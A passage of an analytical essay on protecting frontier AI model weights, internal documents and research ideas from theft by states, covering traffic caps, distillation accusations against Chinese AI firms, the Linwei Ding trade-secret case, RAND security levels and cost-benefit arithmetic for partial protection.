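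The thief also has to start again with each new model, because its weights are a different file. If stealing a model's weights takes 200 days, but the owner replaces the model and removes it from its servers after 180, the thief has only 90 percent of the file and can't get the rest from those servers. An owner who keeps old models running for years, perhaps because some customers dislike change, loses this advantage.

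### Distillation

A cap on traffic protects weights because they are large. Most other ways of copying a model's abilities involve much less data.

| What the thief takes | What he gains | Rough size | Does a traffic cap help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself | 1 TB in the example | Yes |
| The model's answers | Training material for an imitation | 4 GB per billion tokens | Hardly |
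| Internal documents | Methods for building and running AI systems | 6 MB for 2,000 pages of plain text | No |
| A research idea | An improvement to his own future models | From a sentence to a few pages | No |

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. AI developers commonly do this with their own models, but it can also be used to copy a competitor's work. NSA (2026) announced on 8 September that it had issued an advisory on distillation with the FBI and CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency. The advisory names six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

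The agencies claim that Chinese AI companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The agencies say the companies spread requests over many accounts and used middlemen to hide the requests' origin. CyberScoop quotes the agencies describing distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

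These are accusations by one side in a technological rivalry. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected them, and none of the six companies responded to The Next Web. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

Neither the cap nor the check on answers would do much to stop distillation. Ten billion tokens of text come to about 40 gigabytes, or 4 percent of one day's traffic in the 1,000-gigabyte example. A distiller also wants the model's unaltered answers, so rerunning the model would match them as closely as it matches any other customer's. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* acknowledges that distillation requires an entirely different set of defences.

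The agencies suggest checking customers' identities and looking for accounts that run around the clock without the pauses of a human user. They also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web points out that customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers too and have no way of knowing. A company that sells access can hardly prevent distillation completely, because the distiller is buying the product. The company could keep its best model to itself, but it would lose the sales.

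Raising the distillers' costs may not achieve much either. According to the advisory, when a provider blocked one route, the operators' systems automatically switched to another. This resembles Böhme and Moore's weakest-link game, except that each attack costs hardly more than the one before. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the American government's plan from that spring would worry the Chinese companies.

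The quality of the copies that distillation produces is much less certain. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Brown and colleagues, citing research from 2023 and 2024, write that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the originals. Both may be right, since a copy can do well on popular tests and still fall short in other work. The six companies also have their own engineers and research, so answers from American models can't account for all their progress.

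Distillation remains possible even when the weights are secure, but how much that matters depends on what the thief wants. A company that wants to sell a cheap competitor to Claude may be satisfied with an imitation. An intelligence service that wants the model's most dangerous abilities has more reason to steal the weights, because a well-protected model refuses to demonstrate those abilities and leaves few examples to learn from. Secure weights could therefore protect the public from misuse even if the owner loses customers to imitations.

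### Linwei Ding and Google's documents

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee is the case of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. As far as the published charges show, the theft did not involve any model weights.

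In 2023 Ding also founded a company in China that proposed to build systems for training large AI models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document that refers to experience with Google's computing platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

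In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said he had taken thousands of pages for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. But the judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The judge ruled that there was not enough evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the period of the charges, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

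The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with the case (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

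After the August ruling, the case is weak evidence about what states do. Ding looks more like an engineer who wanted to found a company than a spy an intelligence service had placed at Google. But his case shows that a limit on the machines that answer customers would do little against an insider. The roughly 2,000 pages presented at his trial would be about 6 megabytes of plain text. The checking scheme would still allow a hidden flow of 5 gigabytes a day, and at that rate the text could leave in under two minutes.

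An insider could also help to steal the weights themselves, as the employee at Safran's Suzhou site helped hackers steal engine data. Copies may exist in backups and on the machines that train a model, as well as on those that serve customers. Encryption protects a backup only as long as the key stays secret, and a key is short enough to write on a sheet of paper. The owner therefore depends on the people who handle the keys, as the US Navy once did. A thief who has both an encrypted copy and its key is no longer limited by the traffic cap.

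### Research ideas

Research ideas are even harder to contain. The overheard phone call that worried participants in RAND's workshop would leave no record on any computer. Researchers also discuss their work with colleagues and carry what they know to new employers. An owner can keep weights from most of the staff, but the people developing an idea have to know it, just as Fuchs had to know about the bomb design to work on it.

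A stolen idea is worth less than the weights to a thief who cannot afford to train a model, but it may be worth more to a state with plenty of chips and good engineers. Weights give the state one model, which will go out of date, while a better training method improves every model it builds until someone finds a better method. The East German records suggest that stolen know-how helps most when the thief is already close behind, which is where the American agencies place the leading Chinese companies.

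Capping how fast data can leave a network slows the theft of model weights but not of an idea, which takes little time to transfer. Defenders can delay an idea's spread by limiting how many people know it, though this depends on those people not talking. Even then, as with the atomic bomb, secrecy helps only until researchers elsewhere make the same discovery.

### Whether thieves switched

The known dates mostly suggest that these other routes were in use before protection of weights improved, so better protection probably didn't push thieves towards them. Ding began uploading files in May 2022, two years before RAND published its security levels for weights. The advisory traces DeepSeek's distillation to late 2024, before the May 2025 announcement that *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites for Anthropic's traffic limits. With the bugged typewriters and the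 Chinese engine thefts, too, people were using several routes before anyone improved protection of the main one.

Distillation also involves different people from weight theft. It is done by companies that need training data, and they can start as soon as a model goes on sale. These companies may not have the skill to break into a competitor's servers. An intelligence service that fails to steal the weights does not need to order its country's companies to distil the model, because they have their own reasons to do so.

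The choice of targets is little evidence of whether stronger security makes attackers switch from stealing weights to other ways of copying a model. DeepSeek allegedly targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, so it seems to have chosen models for their capabilities, regardless of how well each owner guarded the weights. A proper test would compare developers with equally good models but different levels of security. If stronger security causes switching, the better-guarded developers should face more distillation and more approaches to their staff. Outsiders can't make that comparison because companies publish too little about their security and the attempts to breach it.

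Weight security may still affect how long the other routes stay in use. A company that had the complete weights of a current American model would have much less reason to pay for billions of tokens of its answers. Continued distillation is therefore weak evidence that these six companies do not have the weights of the models they are copying. It is not evidence that intelligence services lack the weights, since they might withhold a copy from their country's companies to avoid revealing how they got it.

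A rival without the weights can still imitate the model or use stolen documents, which limits what the owner gains by securing the weights. If these two methods together give the rival 40 percent of what the weights would, perfect protection of the weights keeps at most the other 60 percent from the rival.

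## Whether partial protection justifies its price

Nobody has measured how much theft by states a given security budget prevents. People who set these budgets have to rely on expert judgement, so it matters how the experts reached it. Some experts have seen secret cases that outsiders cannot check, and some have a stake in the answer.

### The Defense Science Board's six tiers

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) assesses what the US Defense Department could expect to achieve against the strongest attackers. A task force of 24 outside advisers spent 18 months on the study and heard more than 50 briefings from officials, companies and researchers. They looked for a measurement that would predict how secure a system was but found none in government, industry or universities, so they relied on the record of foreign break-ins and on exercises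 in which the military's own "red teams" played the attacker. These teams almost always got in, using tools that anyone could download.

| Attackers | What they can do | What the task force thought defence could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers I and II | Exploit flaws that are already known | Good defences can stop them |
| Tiers III and IV | Find new flaws and exploit them | Fixing known flaws is not enough, so the defender must also plan for a successful attack |
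| Tiers V and VI | Spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in well-protected systems; Tier VI also uses spies and physical access | Full defence is impossible, so the defender must also rely on deterrence |

The task force placed only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, in the top two tiers. It accepted that a Tier VI attacker with enough time might get into almost any target, but thought each operation would be expensive. It also thought top attackers usually try simple methods first, to avoid exposing their best ones. If so, blocking the simple methods forces even an attacker whom the defender cannot stop to risk tools and agents that he would rather save.

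The task force said that protecting every military system against the top tiers was "neither feasible nor affordable". It recommended the highest protection only for the nuclear forces and a small part of the conventional ones, for example 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds. It roughly estimated that this would cost more than $500 million a year and take three to five years. Better defences against the lower four tiers would cost less than $50 million a year and take six to 18 months.

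The task force's best example of cheaper security came from large defence contractors. After a series of break-ins in 2005, their chief executives made security a priority, and auditors began regularly testing each part of the companies' networks. According to the Defense Science Board, this made success "much harder (more expensive)" for attackers and gave security staff more time to hunt for intruders. The Board published no figures to support this, and because its members came from the private sector, some may have been judging their own industry.

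The advice to protect a small part of the whole is hard to apply to secrets. The task force was mainly concerned with whether weapons would work during a cyberattack, and an air force with 20 protected bombers can still fight after an enemy has disabled the rest. But a secret is only as safe as its least protected copy. An AI developer could follow the advice only by choosing a few models to protect and keeping every copy of them on protected machines.

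### What RAND's experts thought each level would buy

RAND used a more systematic method for its 2024 study of model weights. Of its 32 experts, 14 worked at leading AI companies and six were government specialists in information security. RAND asked them to rate, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each of 38 attack types was for each class of attacker. The experts then commented on draft scores and discussed them at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave no numbers, so the published scores are rough summaries of opinion rather than true averages.

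By these scores, eight of the 38 attack types are probably out of reach for hobbyists, criminal groups and insiders (OC1 to OC3) but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that has prepared only for criminals may not have considered those eight. But if less capable attackers can use most of the other 30, a company that defends itself well against criminals has already dealt with most of the methods a state might try, though not necessarily with the skill a state would bring to them.

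The experts rated a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 security. They counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief never reached them. The scores help an owner decide which attacks to prepare for, but they do not measure how much harder theft becomes when the owner moves from SL3 to SL4. On that question, RAND gives only the experts' view of what a set of measures should achieve.

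| Step | Main additions | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 to SL2 | Good standard practice everywhere; weights only on a limited number of monitored servers | Little beyond the cost of doing ordinary security thoroughly |
| SL2 to SL3 | Fewer people with access; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; protection against insiders | Free access for many researchers |
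| SL3 to SL4 | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; chips that shield the weights while running them; occasional tests of employees' integrity | Much more productivity and convenience than at SL3 |
| SL4 to SL5 | Complete isolation of weights outside commercial use; supervision of everyone who enters | Years of development, probably with help from national security agencies |

RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level (SL) to the next, but gives no cost figures. It asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A thief with an even chance of getting through each layer would have a 25 percent chance of getting through all of them at SL3, about 6 percent at SL4 and 0.4 percent at SL5. These odds are illustrative, and real layers are rarely independent. If one administrator can switch off three of the eight layers at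 SL5, recruiting him raises the thief's chance from 0.4 percent to about 3 percent.

RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their disagreements grew with each level. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that access to the weights be cut to the low tens of people, which others thought unnecessary or impossible. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective and harmful to the business.

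The experts agreed more on which measures to include than on which provided the most protection. An owner who can afford only half of the SL4 measures therefore cannot tell from the study whether that half would provide most of the protection or very little.

### Whether a state is too expensive to stop

The pessimistic view is that a determined state will get in and that trying to stop it would cost too much. The Defense Science Board came close to the first claim when it said it was "impossible to completely defend against the most sophisticated cyber attacks", but it still thought a few systems worth protecting to the highest standard. The forum commenter jbash denied that "state proof" protection exists, but he or she was also talking about certainty and did not address whether a lower chance of theft would be worth paying for.

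A list of known breaches does not give a failure rate, because nobody publishes a list of the operations that states abandoned or failed to complete. Pessimists can still point to many breaches of organizations that had strong reasons to protect themselves. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the summary of a podcast interview, mentions breaches of Iran's secret nuclear programme and of most American government agencies.

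The claim about the burden of security comes from *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, where Brundage, an AI policy researcher, sets out the pessimists' case before disagreeing with it. He thinks the main burden is the time security takes from research and product development. A company could not accept a measure that slowed its work by 50 percent, or that annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor. Requiring a government security clearance for everyone would not work either, because many essential staff are not American citizens.

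Brundage does not offer the 50 percent as an estimate. He writes that most security measures have a much smaller effect, but that introducing all of them at once would be very disruptive. His essay is an informal argument, and neither he nor RAND measured how much any security measure slowed a real AI company.

### Making theft cost more than training

Brundage would protect the weights and accept that many of a company's ideas will leak. He relies on the weights being large and on few people needing direct access to them. He aims to make stealing the weights cost much more than recreating them. If this deters a thief who compares the two costs, raising the cost has the same result as preventing the theft outright.

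Partial protection could deter a state from stealing a model if it made theft more expensive than training an equivalent one. Suppose that training would cost the state $1 billion and each attempted theft costs $200 million. If half of the attempts succeed, a stolen model costs $400 million on average, so theft is cheaper. If the owner reduces the success rate to one in ten, the average cost rises to $2 billion, and the state would do better to train its own model.

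Delay also helps, because recreating a model takes less computing power as time passes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, recreating a model would take about 43 percent less computing power after a 200-day delay, and the thief might do that rather than wait for the stolen copy.

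If the state cannot get enough chips, recreating the model might take years at any price, so theft would remain attractive even if it cost $2 billion. Brundage expects American export controls on chips to help keep American companies ahead. If he is right, the controls also make stolen weights more valuable and raise the cost that security must impose on attackers to deter theft.

Brundage's historical examples support part of his argument. He notes that nuclear weapons are so well guarded that building one is a better option than stealing one. The atomic spies stole the bomb's design but never a bomb, which fits his view that objects are easier to protect than ideas. However, the owner would notice a missing warhead sooner than a copied file. His other example is the secret keys that authenticate much of the internet, which their owners have usually kept safe for decades. These keys can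 stay in a vault most of the time, whereas a commercial model's weights must be in use all day to serve customers.

His choice of what to protect is at least practical. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights but only the second of five levels for its ideas. The lowest two levels for ideas require little beyond good industry practice, while the highest two would change how the whole organization works.

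### The case for building SL5

Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government and AI companies spend two to three years developing the means to reach the top level. Companies would not have to use the new tools at once, so developing them would not in itself slow AI research. With the tools already developed, the government could protect a model quickly if it turned out to matter for national security.

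Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and suggests starting with small prototypes. Twenty billion dollars is 100 times what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra, although the same buildings could protect many models over the years. Nevo argues that companies will not pay for the facilities themselves, because much of the harm from a theft falls on others and a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't will fall behind them.

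Nevo suggests that prototypes could be used in an emergency to protect models found to be dangerous after training. By then, the weights would have spent months on less secure machines, and moving them would not secure any copy already stolen. The option is therefore most useful to an owner who recognizes that a model is dangerous before it finishes training.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design with a narrower purpose, which is to run finished models at SL5. The building would use links that physically allow data to travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that key components behave as intended. RAND says such centres can be built today with proven technology, though in 2024 it said SL5 was not yet possible.

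The two statements are compatible, because the new design gives up much of what makes a commercial data centre useful. It has limited connections, fixed software and few people with physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trials. It also protects only models that are already trained. RAND still calls for detailed design work and prototypes, and the design's SL5 rating will remain a judgement about a plan until someone builds one and skilled attackers fail to break in.

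Thiergart and colleagues instead wrote requirements that a company could follow. They worked for several months with leading AI companies, government partners and security experts, and added their requirements to an existing catalogue of American government security controls. They admit that some of their requirements depart significantly from current practice, but expect that engineers can make them more practical. The companies' participation makes the requirements more likely to be realistic, but it does not commit the companies to adopting them.

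These proposals do not independently confirm one another. Nevo led the study that defined SL5, contributed to the later study on ideas and commented on Brundage's essay before publication. The task force's standard also takes its definition from RAND. The people involved know the subject well, but they would probably share any mistake in the original definition of what it takes to stop a state.

### What developers have promised

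Several AI companies have published policies that link a model's abilities to the safeguards it must have, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In 2024, RAND wrote that such policies often specified which attackers a model should be safe from but did not yet include concrete plans for the security measures.

Nevo later criticized two newer policies. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework planned only SL2 for a model that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop organized criminals, let alone a state. According to Nevo, version 2 of OpenAI's framework did not commit the company to any concrete security measure, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these policies, so these criticisms may not apply to later versions.

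A company that promises only partial protection may be honest about its limits. Brundage writes that some companies admit they cannot yet stop sophisticated states but are working towards it, while others do not even aim to. A company can also do more than it has promised. Anthropic limits outgoing traffic, which shows that a company can adopt at least one of the controls that RAND's experts argued about and still serve customers.

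A company's public policies are therefore poor evidence of how secure it is and better evidence of how much it thinks it can promise and still compete with companies that promise less.

### A break-even example

Gordon and Loeb's 37 percent rule does not fit an AI developer, but the developer can still work out which assumptions would make a security measure worthwhile. The hypothetical example below counts both the benefit and the drawback in days.

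Suppose a security measure makes the theft of a model take 200 days longer, as a 200-fold slowdown of a one-day transfer roughly would. A state has a 50 percent chance of making one attempt this year, and the attempt will eventually succeed with or without the measure. The expected delay is then

0.5 × 200 = 100 days

If a security measure gains a developer 100 days in a year but slows the developer's own work by 5 percent, the developer loses about 18 days of progress and comes out about 82 days ahead. If it slows the work by 50 percent, the developer loses about 182 days, which is more than the measure gains. The developer breaks even at a slowdown of about 27 percent (100 ÷ 365).

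Whether partial protection is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance of an attempted theft, which the developer can only guess. If that chance is 10 percent, the expected delay falls to 20 days, and any slowdown above about 5.5 percent outweighs that benefit. Two careful people who agree on everything about the measure itself could therefore still disagree about adopting it if they estimate the chance of an attempt differently.

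The calculation also treats a day lost by the thief as equal to a day lost by the developer, which is often wrong. Delay can never be worth more than the time the theft would have saved the thief. If he would have built an equally good model in 120 days anyway, stealing one could save him at most 120 days. A measure that delays him by 200 days makes the theft useless, but it gains the developer only 120 days if the thief attempts the theft, or 60 on average. The break-even slowdown then falls to about 16 percent.

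The time a developer loses to security measures also accumulates, while the delay they impose on a thief does not. A thief who gets each new model 200 days late stays 200 days late, however many models he steals. A developer who works 5 percent more slowly loses about 18 days every year, which adds up to 200 days in about 11 years. At a slowdown of 27 percent, this takes about two years. Measures that slow development may therefore make sense during a short, dangerous period but not as a permanent policy.

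If security measures delay a developer's release, the delay may also hold back a rival that depends on copying the developer's models, by theft or by distillation, because the rival has less to copy. But domestic competitors that have not slowed down can take the developer's customers. A government might accept this, since the country keeps its lead even if the company that paid for the security loses its place to a domestic competitor with weaker security. This is one reason for governments to share the cost or apply the same requirements to every leading company.

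For some harms, the length of a delay is a poor measure of its value. A 100-day delay is worth far more if software makers use it to fix the flaws a stolen model could find than if everyone carries on as before. A developer who values delay should decide in advance how to use the time.

### When one copy is a total loss

A thief with one complete copy of the weights can make as many more as he likes. Critics of partial protection argue that reducing the number of thefts from five to one achieves little, because the first theft does nearly all the damage.

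Lowering the chance that model weights are ever stolen has value even if a single theft would cause the entire loss, although having fewer thefts would not then be a success. If losing the weights would cost $10 billion, reducing the chance from 50 to 40 percent saves an expected $1 billion. Delaying a theft can also help if the weights lose their value quickly.

The argument is stronger when several companies have models that are equally useful to the thief. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of having its weights stolen. The thief then has about a 97 percent chance of getting at least one model. If one company halves its risk, that figure falls only to about 95 percent, but if all five do, it falls to about 76 percent. A single company's security may protect its own business, but it does little to keep that kind of model from the thief unless the others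 improve theirs too.

### When partial security gives false confidence

An owner who believes the weights are safe may take risks he would otherwise avoid, such as training a more dangerous model. If he halves the chance of theft but doubles the harm a theft would do, he has paid for security without reducing the expected harm. A label such as "SL5" encourages this mistake, because it sounds more like a guarantee than RAND's cautious definition does.

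The Defense Science Board warned that tests can reveal a weakness but can never prove that a system is secure. Nevo wants American intelligence and military agencies to attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. If each attempt had a 30 percent chance of success, ten failures in a row would happen only about 3 percent of the time. If the chance were 5 percent, they would happen about 60 percent of the time. Ten straight failures would therefore be good evidence that a defence is not very weak, but would not show whether it is strong or nearly perfect.

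An owner with partial protection should guard against overconfidence by stating precisely what the security should achieve and preparing for a theft anyway. The board gave similar advice for middle-tier attackers, whom it expected to succeed sometimes. Abandoning partial protection would not solve the problem, since an owner with weaker security can be overconfident too.

### When suspicion falls on staff

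A foreign intelligence service has more reason to target employees as networks become harder to break into. The participants consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even the weakest class of attacker could often obtain ideas through people. The top two levels for protecting ideas include government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Nevo also suggests new screening for AI staff, possibly with exceptions to employment law, and cites nuclear power as a precedent.

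Most of this burden would fall on innocent people. If a company had 2,000 employees, two of them spies, and its screening programme caught 90 percent of spies and wrongly flagged 2 percent of everyone else, it would flag about 40 innocent employees and, on average, fewer than two spies. About 96 percent of those flagged would be innocent. If investigators treated foreign relatives or foreign travel as warning signs, many of the 40 would be immigrants, on whom AI companies depend. Some would leave, and the company might lose more from this than it would have lost to the spies.

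Owners can avoid much of this harm by reducing the number of people able to steal the weights. If only 30 people could, the same programme would wrongly flag fewer than one of them on average. Everyone else, whatever their background, could work through software that doesn't let them copy the weights. Requiring two people to approve every transfer also treats everyone equally, and would catch a trusted employee like John Walker more reliably than an interview about his loyalty.

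Rules that stop an engineer from copying the weights alone can also protect staff, because they give a foreign intelligence service less reason to threaten the engineer's family. But they work only for secrets that people can use without knowing them. Researchers have to know the ideas they work with, so a company that wants to protect its ideas from a state must still decide whom to trust.
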